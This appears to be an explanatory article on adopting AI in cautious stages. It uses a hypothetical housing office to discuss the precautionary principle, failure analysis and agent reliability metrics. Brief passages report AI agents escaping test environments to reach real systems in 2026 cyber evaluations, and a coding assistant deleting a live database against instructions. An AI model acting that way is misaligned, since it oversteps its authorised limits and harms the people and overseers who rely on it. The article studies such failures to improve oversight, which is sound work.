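# Adopting AI in cautious stages: reliability tests, disclosure, human checks and continuing control

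## What it means to adopt AI in cautious stages

Adopting AI in cautious stages, or staged adoption, means that an organisation starts with narrow use of an artificial intelligence system and widens it only when the evidence from one step justifies the next. The organisation studies the system, tests its reliability, tells people about the risks, adds human checks and keeps control after launch. Guidance and practice in several fields, including medicine, law, banking and government, share these five steps, though no single document founded the approach.

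The developer is the organisation that builds the AI system, and the adopter is the organisation that uses it in its own work. The system includes the model, its data, software, tools and permissions, and the people who work with it. Two adopters of the same model therefore have different systems, and the developer's test results apply only partly to each.

An adopter, like a developer, has to make decisions about an AI system before it can know all the ways the system will fail. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agentic systems (those that plan and carry out tasks over many steps, with tools) may behave in ways that are hard to anticipate before deployment, so deployment should be a governed stage with criteria for release, update and withdrawal. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) makes a similar point about the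 most capable models, whose developers decide on release while uncertain about the downstream effects. An adopter usually knows less than the developer about the model but much more about its own files, staff and public. It has to answer the question posed in *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), a proposal for scoring a system's fitness for each particular deployment: "is this AI allowed to operate here, for this purpose, under these conditions?" A developer's description of what a model can do in general does not answer that question.

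### A housing office with 1,000 files a week

A hypothetical public housing office wants AI to summarise 1,000 case files a week. Each file holds a tenant's applications, rent record, repair requests and letters, and a caseworker reads it before deciding on a transfer, a repayment plan or an eviction notice. Reading is slow, so files wait in a queue, which the office hopes to shorten with one-page summaries.

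Most mistakes in a summary, such as a clumsy sentence or a misspelt street, would do little damage. A serious error is one that could lead to a wrong decision about a person or to a loss that is hard to reverse. For this office, that means any error that could change a tenant's case, such as leaving out a doctor's letter about damp and a child's asthma, or misdating a payment so that a tenant who paid on time appears to be in arrears. Such an error counts even if a caseworker notices it in time, because the office needs to know how often the system makes serious errors as well as how often caseworkers miss them.

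Even a small error rate matters when the volume is high. If one summary in a hundred contained a serious error, the office would produce ten bad summaries a week, or about 520 a year. Omissions are worse than other errors because a caseworker who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing.

### The five steps

| Step | The adopter's question | Evidence it supplies |
|---|---|---|
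| Understand | What is the system for, how does it work, and whom could it hurt? | A list of uses and of the failures that matter |
| Assess reliability | How often does it fail, on which cases, and how badly? | Error rates and known weak spots |
| Disclose | Who needs to know about the risks, and what can they do about them? | Objections, questions and error reports from staff and the public |
| Add human checks | Who can catch the remaining errors before they do harm? | A record of what the checkers caught and missed |
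| Keep control | Does the system still work as it did in the tests, and can the adopter stop it? | Logs, complaints and incidents, which go back to the first two steps |

The order matters because each step draws on the ones before it. If nobody in the housing office has worked out that a medical letter can decide a transfer, the test files may contain no medical letters, and a good test score will mean little. Without error rates, the office can tell tenants only that AI may make mistakes, which gives them nothing to act on. A caseworker who knows that the system tends to drop handwritten enclosures can check for them. That caseworker might review every summary before it takes effect (a human in the loop) or watch a system that acts first and step in when something looks wrong (a human on the loop).

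The office sometimes has to repeat earlier steps. The developer may replace the model, the office may redesign its forms, or a manager may decide that the system should draft letters to tenants as well as summaries. Any of these changes gives the office a different system from the one it tested, so the old error rate is weak evidence about the new system. The office has to assess it again, and perhaps narrow its use in the meantime. It also has to reassess if caseworkers keep finding wrong dates during their checks, because they have found a failure that belongs on the first list.

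Writers on risk developed similar procedures well before the current wave of AI. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes one from 2001, Joel Tickner's "precautionary assessment". Its six steps cover the scope of the problem, the people it affects, who must show what, the likely impacts, the alternatives and finally the choice of a precaution. Tickner treats the decisions as provisional, part of a continuing effort to improve understanding and reduce harm.

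### The precautionary principle

Tickner's procedure is one way of applying the precautionary principle, the idea that serious possible harm can justify protective action before anyone has proven the harm. The principle developed in environmental policy, partly out of regret that regulators had disregarded early warnings about substances such as asbestos because they lacked proof. By the time the proof arrived, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

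Two texts supply the usual wordings of the precautionary principle. Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) rules out using "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage. Six years later, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists agreed on a more demanding version at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), does not require the threatened damage to be serious or irreversible, and it puts the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity instead of the public. It also calls for an open process that includes the people at risk and examines all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

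Rio is the standard example of the weak form of the principle, which permits action under uncertainty. Wingspread moves towards the strong form, which puts the burden of proof on whoever introduces the technology. There are many other versions. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) lists four, taken from Richard Stewart. They range from holding that uncertainty does not rule out regulation to prohibiting an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) says the principle has no universally accepted definition, though most experts agree that it does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof.

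### Sunstein's objection and the reply from proportion

Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything on safety. He objects to the strong form, which he takes to require regulation whenever there is a scientifically plausible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Regulation carries such risks too, for instance when it drives people to a more dangerous substitute, and so does leaving things alone. The strong form therefore forbids regulating, not regulating and every step in between. Sunstein thinks people miss this because they look at one risk at a time, and because losing something they have feels worse than missing out on a gain.

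The objection applies to the housing office. If the office refuses the AI, the queue remains, and a family whose file waits another six weeks spends that time in a damp flat. A tired caseworker can also miss the doctor's letter, so a rule against any method that could produce a serious error rules out the caseworkers as well as the AI.

One reply from defenders of precaution, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from Alan Randall, is that Sunstein attacks a straw man. Randall argues that most formulations of the precautionary principle concern only severe dangers, and that the harms of acting and not acting are seldom equal. This seems to describe the formulations accurately, but an adopter cannot assume it knows which harm is greater without measuring. The housing office would need to count the serious errors in caseworkers' own notes and in AI summaries for the same files,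 and compare the two.

In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel grants that the strong form of the principle can contradict itself even with a minimum standard of evidence. The side effects of a precaution can meet the same standard as the threat, and the principle then recommends both for and against the precaution. His answer is that a precaution should be proportional to the plausibility and severity of the threat, which he makes precise with two tests. Consistency requires that the version of the principle used to justify a precaution not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires that, among the precautions that pass, the decision-maker prefer the less costly.

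The rule "If a way of handling files might cause a serious error, do not use it" fails the tests because it also rules out the fallback, since caseworkers reading alone might cause a serious error too. A better rule counts delay as a harm and compares the two methods. If the new method might bring more serious errors or longer waits than the present one, the office keeps deciding by the present method and tries the new one on the side. This rule recommends against a side trial on all 1,000 files, which would lengthen the queue, but allows one on 50 files a week, which would barely affect it. If several small trials pass, the most efficient choice is the cheapest one that still meets the office's safety target. The reason to start small is that the principle also applies to its own side effects.

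Steel also answers the charge that the weak form is trivial. He reads it as a rule about how to choose decision methods. When a threat is serious, it excludes any method that uncertainty can paralyse. For example, if a business case for the summaries depends on a serious-error rate that nobody has measured, it cannot justify either buying the system or delaying endlessly.

### Where staged adoption stands

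Staged adoption is closer to the weak form. It lets an organisation start using a system before anyone has shown it to be safe, on a scale small enough that mistakes are few and people can repair them. It also allows many levels of precaution between a ban and unrestricted use. Sunstein describes a similar approach when he says the main task for the weak form is to match the response to the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might support research, stronger evidence might support disclosing the risk, and still stronger evidence might support controls.

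Unlike Sunstein's ladder, which tightens as evidence of harm comes in, staged adoption loosens as evidence of reliability comes in, so an adopter with no evidence either way stays at the narrow stage. In that respect, it borrows the burden of proof from the strong form of the precautionary principle and applies it to each widening of use, usually through a gate, a standard that the adopter sets in advance. Proponents have to reach a threshold of evidence, but they do not have to prove safety with certainty. Noah Sachs's *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* defends the strong form on the ground that shifting the burden makes firms research the risks of their products before harm occurs. By the same reasoning, an office that buys an AI system on the developer's word gives the developer little reason to test it on housing files.

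Limited use can provide both protection and the missing evidence. Randall argues that a good precautionary remedy should guard against a threat and generate knowledge about it, and that the more likely it is to generate knowledge, the less evidence of danger should be needed to use it. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) applies a similar logic to testing. Evaluators begin with less burdensome methods, move to more demanding ones if the first results are inconclusive or suggest a higher risk, and stop when they have enough confidence in their estimate. The paper describes how to weigh what a test would reveal against its burden as an open problem. In its February 2000 guidelines on precaution, the European Commission likewise called for measures that are proportionate to the chosen level of protection and open to review as new data arrive.

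The larger argument over precaution and AI remains unsettled. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) uses the precautionary principle to argue that states have a duty under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics education project at the University of Texas, doubts that the principle gives much help with such dangers, because experts disagree so widely about the facts. A housing office has an easier problem. It can count its errors and reverse most of them if somebody finds them soon enough. It can also try the system on 50 files before it tries 1,000, whereas the risk of extinction can't be tested in a small trial.

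Two older practices work in the same way. In phased drug trials, researchers give a new medicine to a few people to look for harm, then to larger groups to measure benefit, before a regulator decides on general use. Medicines are also among the few products whose danger European consumers do not ordinarily have to demonstrate themselves, according to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*. In parallel running, an organisation operates an old and a new computer system side by side, uses the old one for the real work, and switches it off only when the new one has met measurable criteria. This is expensive because staff have to keep both systems going and their records consistent, but it lets the organisation fall back on the old system the same day. A silent trial adapts parallel running to AI by running an AI system on live cases while hiding its outputs from the people who decide.

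## Understanding the system and deciding how much caution it needs

Before the housing office runs a silent trial, it has to define the task specifically enough to test, for example as "a one-page summary of a tenant's file for the caseworker who decides the case" rather than "AI for case files". Two people could compare such a summary with the file and mostly agree on whether it was adequate. The office should also write down what the summary is not for, such as recommending a decision, since staff may start asking for recommendations once the summaries look good.

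The office then needs to define an operating envelope, which is the set of users, inputs, tools and conditions to which a claim about the system applies. Its envelope might cover trained caseworkers, typed letters in English, files of up to 80 pages and read-only access to the rent ledger. Handwritten letters, other languages and longer files stay outside the envelope until someone has tested the system on them. A narrow envelope is easier to test, but it can exclude the document that decides a case. If files often include handwritten doctors' letters, the office has to extend its tests to handwriting or let caseworkers read those files without a summary.

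The description should cover the whole system as well as the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, describe a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, the technician accepts it, and the repair is wrong even though no single component appears to have failed. In the housing office, the system includes the scanner that digitises letters, the software that fetches the file, the instructions to the model, and a caseworker with forty files to finish before Friday.

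### What a claim of reliability needs

Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability is valid only if it includes a definition of failure, the range of operating conditions it covers and documented evidence. "The summaries are 98% accurate" includes none of these. The office could use a claim such as "on 1,500 typed files of up to 80 pages, two caseworkers who read everything found three summaries with a serious error".

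The definition of failure should cover how the system works as well as what it produces. Pan and colleagues count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and correct answers that rest on invalid reasoning as failures. They count it as a success when the system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and passes the case to a person. By that standard, a summary that reports page 14 as unreadable is a success, and an office that marked it as a failure would be rewarding a system for guessing.

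Their analysis of self-driving cars shows why failures should be measured relative to use. Companies testing such cars in California reported each disengagement, or each time a car left autonomous mode. Between December 2017 and November 2019, Waymo recorded 224 and Zoox 58, but Waymo drove much further. Its rate was 0.083 per thousand miles, about seven times lower than Zoox's 0.593. A disengagement is also not a crash, and the count misses dangerous driving when nobody takes over. Error reports from caseworkers would have the same gap, because caseworkers can't report a missing letter if they don't notice it is missing.

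Pan and colleagues recommend recording all this in a written "reliability case" before giving a system more autonomy. It covers the intended function, the envelope, the definition of failure, the measures and test data, the monitoring plan, the limits of the evidence, and which changes to the system would require new tests.

### Four levels of failure

Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels, according to where in the system they arise.

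Level 1 is the failure of a technical component, such as when the model invents a payment date or the retrieval software returns an error. Pan and colleagues place two public cases mainly at this level. A Deloitte report for the Australian government contained nonexistent references and a fabricated court quotation, and an Air Canada chatbot gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

Level 2 is a failure of the operational loop, the cycle in which a system gathers information, plans, acts and checks the result. The housing system might rely on last year's copy of a file or skip a check. Each output can still look plausible by itself.

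Level 3 concerns the system's conduct. It applies when the system does something nobody authorised, such as emailing a tenant about arrears, or when it breaches privacy or evades oversight.

Level 4 covers networks of AI systems and how people govern them. Suppose one AI condenses the letters in a file and a second writes the summary from the condensed version. If the first AI leaves out the doctor's letter, the summary will omit it too. A third AI that checks the summary against the condensed version won't detect the omission, because the letter is missing from both.

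A severe incident can involve all four levels. In cyber evaluations in 2026, AI agents got out of their test environments and reached real systems. According to Pan and colleagues, the agents found a way out (level 1), kept going past the intended boundary (level 2) and affected real systems without authorisation (level 3), and the incident exposed weak oversight of the test environment (level 4).

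The levels help an adopter choose a remedy. Better instructions may reduce invented dates, but the dependable way to stop unauthorised emails is to withhold permission to send email. Pan and colleagues advise specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, while restricting its authority as if it were an untrusted account. A summariser that can only read files has few ways to fail at level 3. If the office lets it send letters, it can fail in new ways, even if the model is the same.

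### Listing failures before they happen

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for examining possible failures before they happen. A team takes each part of the system and asks how it could fail, what would cause the failure, what effect it would have, how anyone would notice, and what would prevent or limit the damage. Three rows of an FMEA for the housing office might look like this:

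| Failure | Cause | Effect | How someone would notice | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The summary leaves out a doctor's letter | The scan is faint or handwritten | The office refuses a transfer and a child with asthma stays in a damp flat | The number of documents in the file differs from the number in the summary | The summary lists every document, and a caseworker reads any that the system could not |
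| The summary misdates a payment | The model takes the date of a letter for the date of payment | A tenant who paid on time appears to be in arrears | An automatic comparison with the rent ledger shows a mismatch | The software copies dates and amounts from the ledger, and a mismatch blocks the summary |
| The summary mixes two tenants' files | The search goes by surname | The office decides on the wrong facts and discloses private information | A case number in the summary does not match the request | The system can open only one case number at a time |

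Filling in the fourth column is often the most useful part. The first row, for example, shows that the office needs a document count. Adding one before testing starts costs much less than discovering the problem at an appeal.

Pan and colleagues provide a general FMEA for AI that lists typical causes, warning signs and controls for twelve kinds of failure, from invented content to unsafe actions. Their table has no column for effects. The adopter has to add those, because only someone who knows how the office decides on transfers can say how a missing letter would affect a family. The team should therefore include caseworkers, the staff who scan the post and perhaps a tenants' adviser.

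An FMEA lists only the failures that somebody thought of and doesn't give their rates, so the office still has to measure how often each one happens and add a row whenever testing reveals a new one. The evidence for the controls is also thinner than the table makes it look. Pan and colleagues describe several of the controls they recommend for agents as sound engineering practice, but say that nobody has yet quantified their effect on reliability in the field.

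### What existing guidance asks of adopters

Organisations adopting AI will find too many ready-made checklists. *Harmonizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distilled over 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports into a single framework of 258 recommendations. CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"* groups them into 34 topics under governance, safety, security, privacy, and detection and response. Each recommendation has an "AI score" indicating how far new AI guidance overlaps with what organisations already do. Many of the topics, such as access control, inventories and supply chains, are familiar from ordinary IT management.

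The follow-up turns the recommendations into tasks. Crichton, Reddy and Ji (2026), in *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, broke them into 814 pairs of an action and its object, such as "develop strategy", and merged those into 232 steps with links to more than 1,200 resources. They arrange the steps in a cycle of five stages:

- Review: the organisation assesses its own readiness and, at the end of each cycle, improves its procedures.
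- Planning: it defines objectives, requirements and release criteria, maps its suppliers and data flows, and assesses the risks.
- Implementation: it buys or builds the system, controls access, protects it from attack, tests it, and decides whether to approve it.
- Deployment: it informs people inside and outside about the system and fits it into existing work.
- Operation: it consults the people affected, manages performance, watches for threats and responds to incidents.

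Most of the work of understanding a system belongs in the planning stage. Crichton and colleagues want leaders to review all the assessments together at the end of that stage and then either go ahead or plan again. They also suggest that less mature organisations begin with simpler applications and third-party products.

These numbers measure how much advice exists and how far it overlaps, not which practices prevent harm. Crichton and colleagues say that the guide is not specific to any sector and that adopters need to add their own context. A housing office, for example, would need to add its own step to check for doctors' letters, because none of the 232 steps covers this.

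### How severity, reversibility and scale set the caution

No office can give every failure on its list the same attention. The British government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) ranks risks by a common method, scoring the likelihood and impact of each from 1 to 5 and multiplying the two scores. A likelihood of 1 means a chance below 5%, and 5 means above 80%. The organisation compares the result with its risk appetite, the amount of risk its leaders have agreed to accept. It can then avoid the risk, limit it, transfer some of it to another party, or accept it.

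The likelihood score depends on what the office counts. If one summary in a hundred contains a serious error, the chance for any single file is 1%, which scores 1. But if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a week of 1,000 files is above 99.99%, which scores 5. The office has to choose the unit before scoring, and for decisions about people the weekly or yearly figure seems to give a truer picture of the risk.

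Multiplication also gives the same score to a rare catastrophe (1 × 5) and a near-certain nuisance (5 × 1). Pan and colleagues use a similar product, the probability of a violation times its average severity, and warn that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic. An average over such failures gives little information about the worst of them. Assessing severity, reversibility and scale separately is safer. The more severe a failure is, the rarer it must be for the office to tolerate it. If an error is hard to reverse, the check has to come before the action, but a later correction may be enough for other errors. Scale determines how many people a given error rate affects.

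The housing office could sort its possible uses into tiers on this basis.

| Use | Severity | Reversibility | Scale | Caution before wider use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes of internal meetings | Low | Staff can correct them the same day | A few a week | A short trial, with no tenant data |
| Summaries for booking repairs | Moderate | A second visit puts most mistakes right | Hundreds a week | An FMEA and a test on past files |
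| Summaries for transfers and evictions | High | A lost home may be impossible to give back | Dozens a week | An FMEA, a larger test with many difficult files, and a side trial |

The third use involves fewer files than the second but needs more evidence. Each use is assigned its own tier, so the same model can be in all three, and approval for meeting notes does not cover eviction files.

### What a delay costs

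An adopter can estimate what caution costs. Suppose, with invented figures, that the summaries would save the office £10,000 a week and that a proper test takes 12 weeks, so waiting for it costs £120,000. Suppose also that without testing there is a 5% chance of a £4 million loss, perhaps from a run of wrongful evictions, and that testing would avert 80% of that loss. Testing is then worth 5% × £4 million × 80%, or £160,000, which is £40,000 more than the delay costs. If the possible loss is only £2 million, testing is worth £80,000, which is less than the delay costs.

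At a 5% probability, the break-even loss is £3 million. If the loss would be £4 million, the break-even probability is 3.75%, so an office that guesses 3% instead of 5% reaches the opposite conclusion. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* acknowledges that AI projects lack historical data for such estimates, and its lowest band, below 5%, includes probabilities on both sides of 3.75%. The calculation is more useful for showing which guess matters than for making the decision.

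The calculation also leaves out a lot. The test itself costs money, and the weekly saving assumes that the summaries work. The office may be able to use what it learns from the test in later projects. The calculation compares only 12 weeks of testing with none, but at the £2 million loss, an equally effective test would pay for itself if it took less than eight weeks. The office might also use the system for meeting notes during the test and keep part of the saving.

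The calculation's most serious omission is who bears the loss. The office saves £10,000 a week in staff time, but tenants can lose their homes if the summaries are wrong. A favourable average does not help a tenant who is wrongly evicted, and compensation may not restore the tenancy or a child's place at school. The £10,000 also leaves out the harm a longer queue does to tenants. The office should therefore assess the effects on tenants separately, and not let savings in staff time offset serious harm to them.

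### Does precaution suit general-purpose models?

The approach so far assumes that an adopter can describe a system's job and list the ways it could fail. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank in Washington, doubts that regulators can do this for large language models. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) argues that precautionary risk management developed around older "big data" systems and suits general-purpose models poorly. Its main example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts applications by anticipated risk and imposes the strictest requirements on the high-risk ones. AEI prefers rules for specific applications to one overarching regime.

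Howell (2024) argues in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* that risk management presumes people know the possible outcomes. Generative models adapt and vary endlessly, and people use them within institutions that nobody fully understands either, so nobody can foresee every harm. Howell concludes that some harm is inevitable while society learns, and favours rules for each use, ways to redress harm, and insurance. An AEI commentary cites early locomotives as a warning, because they had to travel under the supervision of a man with a flag. People learned to expect slow machines, and when the rules ended they did not get out of the way in time. Another AEI piece argues that precaution can give the public a false sense of security while delaying the benefits.

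An adopter doesn't have to regulate everything a model can do, because it can define its own use. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that developers build a predictive system for an intended task, and that it can fail when the actual use is slightly different. The intended use of a generative model is harder to define. A housing office that uses one to summarize files can supply much of that definition by choosing one task, one kind of input and one group of users. It can then compare each summary with its file.

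The reply holds only as far as the office enforces the definition. The task is fairly fixed if caseworkers enter a case number in a form and get back a summary. But in an open chat window, they can ask the model to interpret tenancy law or rank tenants by how much trouble they cause, and the test results no longer apply. Even the fixed task can go wrong in unexpected ways, because free text can contain more kinds of error than a score or a yes-or-no answer. Howell is right that a list of known failures can't cover these, which is a reason to start small and give tenants a way to contest decisions. The office can do both and still test for the failures it can foresee. Insurance helps less, since it can pay a tenant after an eviction but can't reverse it.

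The flag analogy is a fair criticism of an adopter that keeps a system permanently at its first stage, where staff never learn how it behaves under a normal load. It is a weaker criticism of one that widens use as evidence comes in. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) describes interest groups that support one principle or the other in the policy debate. An adopter with a defined use can rely more on measurement to decide how much caution it needs.

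### When the supplier reveals little

A developer may publish its model's general test scores but withhold the training data, the known weaknesses or the update schedule. The office then can't fill in parts of its failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). It may not know whether the model has ever handled scanned forms, or whether the developer will replace it next month without notice.

Crichton and colleagues recommend vetting suppliers before purchase and writing privacy, security, intellectual property and liability into the contract. They also recommend model cards, which document a model's training, evaluation and intended use, and an inventory of the system's components. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* has adopters ask which third-party data, software and hardware a product contains, and what contract or licence terms apply to them. For the housing office, the most valuable clause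 might be one that requires advance notice of any change to the model and lets the office keep the old version until it has tested the new one.

A small office may have little power to negotiate with a supplier, but it can test the product on its own files without knowing how it works inside. Such a test is a better guide to how the product handles housing summaries than a general score. But testing can't reveal some risks, such as whether the supplier keeps tenants' medical letters. If the office can't get an answer to a question like this, it should treat the risk as open and either keep that kind of data out of the system or buy from someone else.

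### When staff already use unapproved tools

The careful sequence can also fail because staff are already using AI. Caseworkers with a long queue may be pasting letters into a public chatbot and copying the result into their notes. Nobody has defined an envelope for that use, the office has no logs of it, and tenants' medical details may be going to a company the office has no contract with.

It also spoils the comparison between the AI summaries and caseworkers' own notes. If a chatbot wrote a third of those notes, the office is partly comparing one AI system with another, so a reassuring result is weak evidence that the summaries are as good as notes written by people.

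A ban may only lead caseworkers to hide their chatbot use. Crichton and colleagues recommend an acceptable-use policy with rules that employees can realistically follow, and they advise working with staff to find out why they break those rules. In the housing office, the reason is probably the queue. Before collecting any comparison data, the office could ask caseworkers, without threat of punishment, what they use and for which tasks. It could then approve a tool for low-tier work that involves no tenant data, and explain why the medical letters have to wait. If many caseworkers already rely on chatbots, a 12-week delay would let untested summaries enter live cases for that much longer, which strengthens the argument for starting a small, supervised trial early.

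## Testing whether the system is reliable

Suppose the housing office tries two systems, and each produces an adequate summary 90% of the time. The first fails on the same files in every test, the ones with handwritten letters. The second fails at random, on different files each time the office repeats the test. The office can use the first system fairly safely by giving files with handwritten letters to a caseworker, but it doesn't know which of the second system's summaries to distrust.

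Average accuracy also gives a misspelt street name the same weight as a missing doctor's letter. Pan and colleagues therefore treat average accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) as a measure of capability, or what a system can do. Reliability is how dependably the system does its intended job within its operating envelope, without unacceptable side effects.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), all at Princeton University, try to measure the difference. They start with agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and a New York City government chatbot gave illegal business advice. The researchers looked at what engineers demand of aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial control systems, and found four recurring concerns: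 consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

### A measure for each dimension

Consistency is whether the system gets the same result when it runs again under the same conditions. The tester runs each task several times, records the share of successes, p, and scores the task as (2p − 1)². The tester then averages the scores over all tasks. The formula is based on the variance of a pass-or-fail result, p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50%. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)². A task with a 90% success rate scores 0.64, and one with a 50% success rate scores 0. A task that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, so the score means little without the accuracy.

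With few runs, the score can take only a few values. Four successes in five give 0.36, and three in five give 0.04. A system that succeeded at random half the time would still average 0.2 over five runs, because all five sometimes match by chance. The formula in the preprint had a different problem, which was that it gave 0 to every task on which the runs did not all have the same outcome. Four readers spotted the mistake and Rabanser and colleagues corrected it, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are out of date.

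A system is robust if it keeps working when conditions change in ways that should not matter. Its robustness is its accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. If the summariser correctly handles 80% of files when the scans are straight and 72% when they are slightly crooked, its robustness to crooked scans is 0.9.

Predictability is how well the system's stated confidence matches its results. Rabanser and colleagues measure it with a version of the Brier score, 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A system that states 90% confidence on a task loses 0.01 for that task if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails.

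In this scheme, safety means only how much harm the system does when it breaks a rule in ordinary work. The score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of the violations, where low severity counts as 0.25, medium as 0.5 and high as 1.

The overall reliability score is the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because severe failures are rare and an average would hide them. Suppose a summariser scores 0.8 on each of these three dimensions but makes an error that could lose a tenant their home in 1% of files. If it breaks no other rule, its safety score is 0.99. Including that score would raise the average from 0.8 to about 0.85, so the system would look more reliable even though its errors threaten ten tenancies a week. Rabanser and colleagues treat any worsening in safety as a separate,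 hard constraint. The example suggests that an adopter should also look at the number of high-severity violations, because a safety score of 0.99 looks reassuring even by itself.

### What the Princeton study found

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and 26 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. The researchers ran each task five times, with the models' randomness set to zero where they could control it. They then reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data, and made some calls to outside tools fail. The study calculated 12 metrics across the four dimensions.

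Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* gives the scores, whose ranges across the 15 agents were wide on some measures and narrow on others:

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% |
| Overall reliability (without safety) | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Consistency of outcomes | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| Robustness to reworded instructions | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Calibration of confidence | 0.36 | 0.93 |
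| Telling successes from failures (0.5 is chance) | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The most accurate agent ranked third for reliability. An agent with 27.6% accuracy scored 0.76 for overall reliability, while one with 52.8% accuracy scored 0.73.

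The scales may explain part of the gap between the two trends. Most agents already scored close to 1 for coping with technical faults and changed data formats, so the overall score had less room to rise than accuracy did. The agent with 16.7% accuracy also scored 0.80 for consistency of outcomes, mostly because it failed the same tasks every time. The separate measures are therefore better evidence than the overall score, and some of them support the researchers' conclusion. Agents that could solve a task often failed on some runs, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task.

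The study has other limits. It covers two benchmarks, with one software setup for each, and another AI model judged the safety violations. Setting randomness to zero may make the agents look more consistent than they would be in normal use. The Princeton team added four newer models for the final version and saw the same general trend, but this was the same team extending its own work, and it did not include models released since May 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

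Rabanser and colleagues say current models are far from perfectly accurate on realistic tasks, in response to the objection that reliability will follow as models improve. They agree that a system that is always right would also be consistent and predictable. Consistency is not always desirable, though. Two tenants with the same circumstances should get the same summary of them, but a brainstorming tool should give different answers on different days.

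Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues say this definition does not yet fit general AI agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure or what demands the agent will face. But the housing office has one task, a definition of serious error and an operating envelope, so it can estimate a failure rate in the traditional sense alongside the four scores.

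### Eight successes in a row

If a system succeeds on 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 43% chance (0.9^8) of succeeding eight times in a row, and over a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in eight. In some benchmark results, a task counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which is reasonable when someone can pick out the good attempt. Pan and colleagues recommend reporting how often all the attempts succeed, which is closer to what an adopter needs.

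The same arithmetic applies to a job with several parts. If a file contains eight documents and the system describes each one correctly 90% of the time, only 43% of its file summaries will be entirely correct. To raise that to 90%, the system would need to get each document right 98.7% of the time.

If a system always fails on the same tenth of files, as the first of the office's two systems does, 90% of files will pass all eight runs. If each run instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, 43% of files will pass all eight. Only repeated runs of the same file can distinguish these two patterns of failure.

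When an office uses a second AI as a backup, both systems may miss the same errors. If each misses 10% of errors, multiplying the rates suggests that both will miss only 1%, but if they miss the same ones, the combined rate is still 10%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so an office should measure the combined miss rate instead of calculating it from the separate rates.

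### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A model can look far less capable when the tester demands a higher success rate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures capability with time horizons. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an 80% chance.

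Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a 50% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time) of at least 16 hours. Its 80% horizon was 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% therefore cuts the task length by a factor of at least five, and 80% would still be a poor standard for eviction files. METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

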